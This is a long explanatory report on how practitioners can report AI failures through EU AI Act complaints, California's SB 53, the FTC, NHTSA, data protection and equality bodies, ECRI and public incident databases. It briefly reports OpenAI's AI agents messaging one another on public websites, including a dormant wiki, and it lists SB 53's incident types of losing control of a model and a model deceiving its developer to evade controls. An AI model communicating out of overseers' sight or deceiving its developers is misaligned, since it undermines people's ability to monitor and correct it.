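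The complaint has to concern a rule that already applies. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, so a teacher whose school monitors pupils' faces for boredom can already complain. The high-risk rules about accuracy don't apply yet, so a teacher who thinks an exam-scoring program is inaccurate can't rely on them. The doctor's scribe probably isn't high-risk if it only drafts notes, and dropping a "no" from a note doesn't in itself breach the Act.

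The right authority to notify depends on who built the product and the model inside it. The AI Office supervises most products, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including an AI scribe whose vendor uses another company's model.

Complaints to the AI Office go through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The form requires the complainant's name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. The office gives the complainant a reference number and tells them if the matter is outside its remit. It may forward the complaint to a national authority, but only with the complainant's consent.

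People who fear for their jobs may prefer the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports and lets them follow progress through a secure inbox. It is unclear whether a doctor or teacher can use it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* says it is open to people professionally connected to the companies that provide the models and systems. The European Commission also mentions people connected to deployers, who could include hospital staff.

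The third route is for companies that build products on someone else's model. If a scribe's vendor can't get the technical documentation the Act entitles it to, it can file a signed complaint against the model's developer. But PPC Land points out that the vendor must give its name, and that the developer can get access to the file. A small vendor may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

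National authorities can be harder to find. EU countries had to name theirs by August 2025, but delays in setting them up were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even an existing form may be confusing. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *MDIA Regulatory Complaints Form* covers complaints under Article 85, but the page, updated on 10 August 2026, still describes the article as not yet applying. That appears to be wrong, since Article 85 kept its original start date of 2 August.

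The AI Office must respond more fully to an authority that refers a case than to an individual. It must tell the authority within four months whether it will act, give reasons if it won't, and report on major developments if it does. A practitioner with a strong case may therefore want to persuade the national authority to refer it.

The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many complaints it has received or what it did about them, but it has begun to use its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office made its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the developers' duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It isn't clear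 whether complaints played any part in either step.

### Where less serious failures go

Developers usually don't have to report a failure to an authority if it isn't "serious". The Act does require developers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on how the product performs, including data from deployers. If a school reported an occasional scoring error, the developer would have to analyse the report as part of that monitoring, but wouldn't have to send it to an authority unless the error met one of the Act's other tests. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

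Hennis uses an incident at OpenAI to show how much can fall below the Act's reporting threshold. A group of the company's AI agents wrote messages to one another on public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this in September 2026, after Reuters reported it, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the damage to property was slight, so Hennis concludes that the Act would not have required a report. This seems the natural reading of the Act, though no regulator has ruled on the question.

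### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few American laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a "frontier" model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

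The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

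A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The event must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Almost no failure in a clinic, classroom or newsroom meets these tests. Suppose a patient dies because an AI scribe built on a frontier model recorded an allergy wrongly. The error doesn't involve a stolen model, a loss of control or deception aimed at the developer, and the scribe's vendor probably isn't a frontier developer.

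Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, but have to explain why the event qualifies. The office must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can't order a company to change a model, although the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, so no official count is available yet.

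*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts who advised California's governor, recommended adverse event reporting as a way to learn about harms that arise as people use frontier AI models. It said existing regulators could deal with many of the problems this reporting revealed. SB 53 gives the state information about possible catastrophes but contributes little to that broader aim.

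### When a product doesn't do what the seller claimed

American consumer law is more useful for ordinary failures, because it doesn't depend on how powerful the model is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Anyone can report a company on the FTC's website. The FTC adds reports to a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints.

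A complaint is strongest when it compares a specific advertising claim with evidence from use. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support. A teacher who suspects a similar gap should save the advertisement, note its date, and record how many essays they could verify and how many of those the detector wrongly flagged.

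The FTC can also help deployers get out of a contract. Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools. According to the FTC's complaint, one scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student, and when the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, half of its alarms were false. A 2024 settlement gave some schools the option to cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from making unsupported claims, but did not stop it from selling the scanners.

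State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. Texas brought the case most similar to the doctor's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products.

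If errors like the lost "no" occurred once in 100,000 notes, the doctor would have had about a 0.03% chance of finding another in 30 stored drafts. A vendor could reply that it doesn't classify this error as severe, so the complaint should include a request for the vendor's definition of "severe".

Some state offices forward a complaint to the company and ask for a response, while others only keep it on file in case a pattern emerges. Professional groups may get more attention than individuals, and psychologists have jointly taken their concerns about chatbots to the FTC.

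Neither the FTC nor the states seem to publish a regular count of complaints about AI. The FTC's database took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024, but the published categories don't separate AI products from others. The magazine *WIRED* obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025, through a public records request. Most concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the small number of complaints probably reflects who thinks of contacting the FTC more than how often ChatGPT fails.

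### Vehicles

Drivers have a clearer route in the United States, where anyone, including someone who drives for an employer, can report a suspected safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report should give the vehicle identification number, the software version, the speed and whether automated driving was switched on. The agency publishes complaints without personal details, so drivers can check whether others have reported the same problem.

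Under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, companies must report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles and of vehicles with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. For the assistance systems, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly if the damage passes a threshold.

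The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force carmakers to recall vehicles. It hears about near misses mainly through drivers' complaints, because a car that nearly hits a cyclist produces no crash report. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after identifying 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system in use. The reports came from drivers' complaints, Tesla's crash reports and the press.

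NHTSA doesn't have to respond in substance to an ordinary complaint, but anyone can file a formal petition for a defect investigation. By law, the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial, though it doesn't always meet the deadline. A petition takes much more work than a complaint, so it makes most sense for a union or fleet operator that has records from many vehicles.

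NHTSA publishes more than any other authority in the table, including individual crash reports. But the reports don't show how many miles each company's vehicles drove, so readers can't use them to compare the systems' crash rates.

European drivers should report a failure to their national vehicle authority, such as the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency in Britain. The AI Act's reporting and complaint rules don't cover sectors such as cars, which have their own safety law.

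### Automated decisions about people

If a program wrongly rejects a job applicant or cuts a family's benefits, a data protection authority may be able to act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. People can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision, and usually for a human to review it. Britain loosened its version of these restrictions in 2026 but kept the rights to contest a decision and have a person review it.

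The right to complain to a data protection authority belongs to the person whose data the organisation used. A social worker who sees a risk-scoring program fail can send the authority a tip, but the family can file a complaint and, in the EU, go to court if the authority doesn't report on its progress or outcome within three months. The family can also authorise a non-profit group to complain for it. The privacy group noyb filed such a complaint in 2025 for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children.

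The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, including the records that the doctor's scribe produces. A patient whose record wrongly lists an allergy can demand a correction and complain to the authority if the hospital refuses. The correction protects only that patient, and to change the scribe, the authority would have to investigate why the error happened. It has the power to do so, and even to ban the use of the data. Authorities publish complaint totals but rarely have a separate category for AI.

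Equality bodies deal with systems that treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. In Britain, an individual usually has to bring a claim in a tribunal or court, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can support the claim. The Commission helped fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to the Uber Eats app after its face checks failed to recognise him. The case was settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software discriminated.

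Equality law can help people who can't see inside an AI system, because once a complainant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In the Netherlands, Robin Pocornie, a Black student, complained that exam-monitoring software kept failing to detect her face. The country's human rights institute found enough evidence in 2022 to presume discrimination. The university then produced data on the exam sessions, which Pocornie couldn't have examined herself. Based on that data, the institute concluded in 2023 that the software hadn't disadvantaged her because of her skin colour, though it criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

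The amended AI Act should make such records easier to get. Equality and other rights bodies can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. But companies won't have to produce most of these documents for high-risk systems until the postponed rules apply.

### How serious should a failure have to be?

Regulators have good reasons to reserve mandatory reporting for serious events. At the failure rate that Fox and colleagues found, a million scribe notes a month would generate about 300,000 reports. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if all of them read only scribe reports, each would have more than 8,000 to read a month.

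AI also makes complaints quicker to write. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) describes a rise in submissions to Ireland's data protection authority, which asked people to "submit something short and to the point". Duplicate reports add to regulators' workload. When NHTSA relaxed its crash reporting rules in 2025, the US government said it was removing unnecessary and duplicative requirements. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and argue that policymakers should base them on the purpose of the reporting.

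That argument counts against a high threshold if the aim is early warning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as the first objective of incident reporting, so that authorities can identify "potentially harmful patterns". Suppose scribes in one country drop the "no" from 400 allergy records a month, and one such error in 2,000 causes serious harm. An authority that receives reports only of serious harm would wait five months, on average, for its first one, and longer if nobody connected the harm with the scribe. If doctors reported 1% of the near misses, it would receive about four reports in the first month. The figures are invented, but near misses will give earlier warning whenever they greatly outnumber injuries and people report even a small share of them.

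In February 2022 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking for no apparent reason. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem at the time, so it would have had nothing to investigate under a rule that covered only serious harm.

Duplicate reports can also be useful, because one may add information the other lacks. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, cited by Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. After an AI failure, a hospital may know what happened to the patient while the vendor knows which version was running.

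Lowering the threshold for mandatory reports would still be a mistake if the same reports could lead to fines. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems are designed both to learn from failures and to punish them, because fear of penalties discourages reporting. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

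The most workable arrangement is probably to keep short deadlines for serious incidents, let practitioners report near misses voluntarily, and require companies to send regular totals of smaller failures along with the number of uses. NHTSA's monthly crash reports are a partial model. Totals would spare regulators 300,000 separate reports about allergy lines and similar errors, and provide the base rate that individual complaints lack. But companies would have an incentive to count narrowly, so regulators would need practitioners' own reports to check the totals.

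## Reporting through professional bodies and safety organisations

A doctor's report of one lost "no" may achieve more if it goes through an organisation that hears from many doctors than if it goes straight to a vendor or regulator. The organisation can keep the doctor's name from the vendor, show the case to experts in both medicine and software, and pool reports. If an error produced one report per hospital per year, each hospital would probably treat it as a one-off, but an organisation that collected reports from 200 hospitals would receive about four a week. A company may also find it harder to ignore a body that speaks for the profession than to ignore one doctor.

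These organisations do very different things with a report.

| Kind of body | Example | What it does with a report | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | ECRI | Investigates it, compares it with others and warns users | None, but it can press the manufacturer |
| Specialist registry | The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI | Collects results from routine use, whether or not anyone complains | None |
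| Association or union | The American Psychological Association | Uses it in campaigns and in guidance for members | None, but it can lobby those who have it |
| Professional regulator | A state medical board | Asks whether the professional acted properly | Usually none |

### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

ECRI, a US non-profit that tests medical equipment and investigates accidents, has taken confidential reports of device problems through its Problem Reporting Network since the early 1970s. In August 2026 it extended the network to AI. ECRI now invites clinicians and healthcare organisations to report wrong outputs, malfunctions and unsafe behaviour, including errors caught before they reached a patient. *The Role of ECRI in Medical Device Incidents*, an older account of the network from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, also mentions reports from patients and manufacturers.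 The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so the doctor could report the scribe's allergy error there even if the FDA doesn't regulate the scribe.

ECRI's clinical and engineering staff triage and investigate every report, then tell the person who submitted it what they found. If they believe there is a specific hazard, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the fault, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They also add the report to ECRI's databases and may publish an alert. In the doctor's case, an alert could tell other hospitals to check the allergy line while the vendor was still looking for the cause.

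It is too early to judge the results. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said reports about AI had begun to arrive. ECRI doesn't seem to have published how many it has received, what they describe or whether any led to a repair.

So far the network has published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are. But if about a third of the people responsible for safety are unsure whether they have seen an AI error, the network will probably miss many errors.

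ECRI's other publications draw on reports without showing what happened to each one. *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* describes ECRI's annual list of technology hazards, which uses incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. The misuse of AI chatbots came first on the 2026 list, but the ranking doesn't show how many incidents it was based on.

The FDA has also given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, though Schabacker gave no timetable. The work could show how often AI products are used, which voluntary reports don't, but only for medical devices.

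### Patient safety organisations

ECRI promises confidentiality to people who use its network. A patient safety organisation (PSO) can offer stronger protection, because federal law backs it. A 2005 law forbids punishing staff who report to a PSO, and it also protects the reports themselves. A hospital collects incident reports in a protected system and sends them to the PSO. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain this material or use it in court, so the hospital can study its mistakes without producing evidence for lawsuits. Anyone who knowingly discloses the material without permission risks a fine.

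ECRI runs a patient safety organisation (PSO) jointly with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which it owns. The PSO has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events, but ECRI doesn't say how many involve AI.

The protection may reassure a doctor who signed a note with a wrong allergy entry, but it can also keep the warning from people who need it. A PSO might learn that an AI scribe drops negatives at nine hospitals while a tenth is signing a contract to buy it. Unless the PSO publishes a lesson with the identifying details removed, the tenth hospital and the vendor may never find out.

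The law allows some exceptions. A hospital may share protected material about an FDA-regulated product with the agency or the manufacturer. If the scribe isn't such a product, this exception probably doesn't cover its vendor. The hospital could still share the material if every provider identified in it agrees, or after removing the identifying details.

Hospitals can avoid most of the problem by keeping two sets of records from the start. The law doesn't protect original records, such as the patient's notes, or information that the hospital keeps outside the protected system. The hospital can therefore send the vendor a support ticket with the masked screenshot and the time of the consultation, and send its own analysis of the error to the PSO. Courts have disagreed about exactly what the law protects, so a cautious lawyer may refuse to release anything that has already entered the protected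 system. A doctor who wants the vendor to know about the error can ask whether the hospital has filed a separate ticket.

### Registries run by specialist societies

The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects data whether or not anyone has noticed a failure. Participating hospitals send it the AI program's output for each scan, along with information from the radiologist's report. The registry compares the two and shows each hospital how its results differ from those elsewhere. Because it also counts the scans on which the program and the radiologist agreed, it can reveal that a program has got worse since an update.

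The comparison treats the radiologist's reading as correct. If the program misses a case of pneumonia and the radiologist, reassured by the program, misses it too, the registry will count this as agreement. A radiologist who later discovers the error can report it to ECRI, whose network also covers radiology tools (AuntMinnie, *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*). The College doesn't seem to have published figures on how often its registry has led a developer to change a program.

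Such a registry would be harder to build for scribes. A radiologist usually writes a report on every scan, which the registry can compare with the program's output. A consultation with a scribe often leaves no record except the scribe's draft and the doctor's corrections to it. A registry could count the corrections but not the errors the doctor missed.

### The psychologists' warnings to the FTC

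The American Psychological Association (APA) has campaigned since 2024 against chatbots that present themselves as therapists. That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In December, the parents of two other teenagers also sued. According to Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025), the APA based a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that month partly on the second lawsuit. The campaign therefore seems to have begun more with lawsuits than with psychologists' reports about their patients.

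The letter urged the FTC to investigate whether Character.AI and other chatbot companies were deceiving the public. The FTC confirmed that a commissioner had received it, and in January 2025 the two sides were arranging a meeting. In February the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, made the case to an FTC panel. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), he said that a human therapist who gave answers like the chatbots' could have lost their licence.

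Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint dated 10 June, also went to the FTC, as well as to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. According to Consumer Federation of America (2025), 22 groups joined it, including a health workers' union. They complained that the harm was avoidable and that nobody had yet acted on it.

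On 11 September 2025, nine months after the APA's letter, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders began a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they didn't require any company to change its product. They focused on children and on chatbots as companions, while the APA's letter was mainly about chatbots that claimed to be therapists. The FTC doesn't seem to have published the study's findings.

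Two commissioners explained their votes, and neither mentioned the APA. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) cites press reports and the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders* (2025) cites newspaper articles from 26 April and 21 May. But Holyoak also said she had encouraged a study in a speech on 22 April, before those articles appeared. The APA's warnings might have prompted that speech, but so might the lawsuits or earlier press coverage.

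The companies' changes are also hard to credit to the APA. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers in its defence, according to Harrison Dupré in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, but it had revised them after the first lawsuit, before the APA wrote its letter. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after Raine's parents sued and nine days before the FTC's orders. In October Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The APA had some part in that decision if it helped bring about the regulators' questions, but the public documents don't establish that it did.

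The campaign clearly gave the APA access to lawmakers and regulators. Five days after the FTC's orders, Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates (Prinstein, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). In November, the APA and the American Psychiatric Association both advised an FDA committee on mental health devices that use generative AI (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). A psychologist with one worrying case would have had little chance of speaking at any of these meetings.

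### Members' evidence and members' interests

An association can strengthen its case by asking members what they have seen. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* described an APA survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% of whom said their patients were using AI. The figure shows that patients' AI use comes up in ordinary practice, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot gave a patient harmful advice.

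Journalists have gathered more direct evidence of failure. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. The BBC had earlier complained to Apple about false summaries of its own news, but the joint test covered four assistants and 18 countries and, as an organised audit, also measured how often the assistants failed.

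Professional bodies can have a stake in the AI they warn about, as when broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences or psychologists compete with chatbots for clients. The nurses' union National Nurses United also had a stake in its 2024 survey, which asked members about software that scores how ill patients are. More than two thirds of the nurses whose employers used such software said that its scores didn't match their own assessments. Hospitals can use these scores to decide how many nurses a ward needs, so low scores can leave the union's members with fewer colleagues. The nurses may still be right, but to find out, someone without a stake would have to compare both sets of assessments with what happened to the patients.

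The scope of a professional body's warnings can coincide with its interests. The APA's November 2025 advisory covered chatbots and wellness apps sold to consumers, but not the tools psychologists use in their own work (APA, 2025). There is a reasonable explanation, since consumers may have no professional to catch a mistake, and the APA has published separate ethical guidance for psychologists who use AI. Prinstein also told the Senate that AI could widen access to treatment, which someone seeking only to protect psychologists' income would have little reason to say.

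The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and doesn't treat patients, has similar concerns. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reported in November that, according to experts, developers' claims could mislead users into thinking a chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's. This doesn't prove every claim the APA has made, but it makes self-interest a poor explanation for its central warning.

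### Discipline for the professional

Professional regulators decide who may practise, and they can warn, suspend or strike off a member. If a colleague complains about a wrong allergy entry in a note written by an AI scribe, a medical board can ask whether the doctor checked the note before signing, but it can't order the vendor to fix the scribe. Similarly, when judges fine lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, the fines don't change the chatbot. Reporting a problem to a professional regulator is therefore unlikely to get the product fixed, and practitioners who missed an error themselves should get advice before sending the regulator an account of it.

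Much official guidance also advises people on using AI but leaves the product unchanged. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), prepared jointly with the state's professional licensing division, sets out how licensed therapists should use AI responsibly. The APA's June 2026 guide, summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), similarly advises patients to verify a chatbot's advice and limit the time they spend with it. Such advice can protect people immediately, but a patient in crisis may be least able to follow it.

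The associations can fairly answer that they also ask more of companies. The American Medical Association wants developers to share responsibility for harm and has written to members of Congress to ask for stronger safeguards on mental health chatbots. However, most of the proposed duties on developers have yet to take effect, while the advice to users is already in force.

A professional regulator can influence an AI product when the company behind it needs the regulator's permission to operate. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help recover small debts. The authority made named solicitors responsible for the system's work and noted that the system would not propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing.

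Some American states have extended professional licensing law to AI companies. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and the state's licensing department can fine violators. Since January 2026, California's health licensing boards have been able to act against developers whose products imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice. These laws address the conduct the APA complained about, but they wouldn't help a doctor whose AI scribe leaves the word "no" out of a note, because the scribe doesn't pose as a professional.

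### When the company doesn't answer

None of these bodies can make a developer reply. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, most AI mental health tools operate independently of guidelines from bodies such as the APA. ECRI can encourage a manufacturer to correct a hazard, but if the manufacturer refuses, ECRI's main recourse is to warn its customers and the regulator.

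A safety alert can be effective when a tool's customers are hospitals, which can delay a purchase or switch the tool off. It works less well for a consumer chatbot, whose millions of users are unlikely to read the alert.

An association can also use procedures that oblige a regulator to respond. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take a particular action, and the agency must respond within 180 days, though the response may just say that it needs more time. In Britain, consumer bodies chosen by the government can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. A professional association without that status could give its members' evidence to Which? or another body that has it.

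## Public databases of AI incidents

A practitioner who gets no answer from a company or a regulator may still want a public record of the failure. Several organisations run free online databases of AI failures, which a hospital or school can search before it buys a product. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") both take submissions from anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, records flaws in AI systems, including flaws that haven't hurt anyone.

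The sizes in the table date from different times. The figures for the AI Incident Database come from *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's lead editor, Atherton (2026), and *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by its founder, McGregor (2026). The OECD figure is the count that the OECD itself displays. The figures for AIAAIC and AVID are older and come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, by Agarwal and Nene (2025).

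| Database | What it records | Open to practitioners? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Yes | Incidents numbered up to 1,618 (July 2026), with 6,173 source reports (May 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies, including ethical disputes | Yes | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | No (as of 2024) | About 17,048 (September 2026) |
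| AVID | Flaws in models, datasets and systems | Yes | About 40 (September 2024) |

The OECD's monitor is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards and uses software to process the news. The OECD marks the reasons for each label as "AI generated". One entry from September 2026 describes a start-up's study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand, but only in simulations. AIAAIC is broad in a different way. It has listed smog from a data centre's gas turbines, though Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused the smog. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult.

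### How a submission becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database asks for a link to a published source, along with its title, author, date and full text. Submitters can stay anonymous. The database encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, and lists Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor as editors who handle submissions.

Their rules are public. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

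- Did a specific event take place?
- Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there real harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editors then check whether the database already has the event. If it does, they attach the new source to the existing entry. Otherwise they create a new entry with its own number, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags for the alleged developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. They use words such as "allegedly" where the facts are disputed, and don't judge whether allegations are true.

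The procedure has no step for telling the developer. A developer can learn of an entry by reading the database or subscribing to its notifications, but a practitioner who wants to be sure the developer knows has to send them the link.

AIAAIC works much the same way. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each database to see how the process worked. Both databases review submissions before publishing them, and Agarwal and Nene don't mention either one notifying developers. AIAAIC's public spreadsheet lists the country, the sector and the system's purpose, but only paying members can see its data on harms. Neither database has a field for the software version, the severity of the incident or its cause, so even a careful report like the doctor's would lose some of its most useful details.

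### Why a failure in a clinic may not qualify

The editors would probably exclude the "no" missing from the doctor's note, because the doctor corrected it before anyone relied on the note. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay in a private draft. They accept a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, and not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. For example, they would accept a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A scribe's vendor could argue that the doctor's check is part of the product's design.

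If the doctor had signed the note and the patient had come to serious harm, the event would pass the harm test but still have no public source, because the patient's record is confidential and the hospital's incident report is internal. The editors prefer official documents and independent journalism, and rank first-hand social media posts last. They accept such a post when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. To use that option, the doctor would have to describe a patient's case in public, probably under their own name. AIAAIC's definition of an incident also requires that the event "becomes public".

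The main limit for practitioners is that a failure only a doctor or teacher has seen may not enter a database until a journalist, court, regulator or researcher publishes something about it. For example, one of the alleged strokes involving the TruDi surgical navigation system followed an operation in May 2023. The AI Incident Database added the case between May and July 2026, a few months after Reuters reported on the device.

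Lawyers' errors with AI become public more easily because courts publish filings and rulings. Of the 148 incidents that the database added in those three months, 19 involved false citations and similar errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records. In one of these, the legal research tool Westlaw CoCounsel reportedly invented quotations. But Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The database also added many incidents from Kosovo in that period because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases.

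Most entries probably begin with an editor reading the news rather than with someone who saw the failure. By July 2026, Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents, more than half the total, and anonymous submitters had contributed 156. The sources are also concentrated. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, *The Guardian* had supplied the most reports, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

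Practitioners can sometimes get around the problem by publishing their own evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions an entry about a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital researchers had shown that it made far more errors in use than its developer advertised. A hospital that has audited its AI scribe could publish its results too.

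Under the current rules, an audit that gives an error rate without describing individual events would be filed as an "issue", not an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced that category after a backlog built up of submissions that described risks but no actual event. AVID may suit such an audit better, since it doesn't require harm to have occurred. Auditors can also use the FLARE-AI form to prepare one report for several databases.

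### What aviation has that AI lacks

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, with air safety as a model. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that flying became safe because the industry committed itself to learning from every failure, while AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. The AI Incident Database also cites an 81-fold fall in aviation's fatality rate since 1970. Better aircraft, navigation and pilot training must account for much of that fall, so the figure doesn't show what a database can achieve without them.

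Aviation's records are also based on investigations. After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists to examine the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance history. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes. It can't order anyone to make those changes, but the transportation department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

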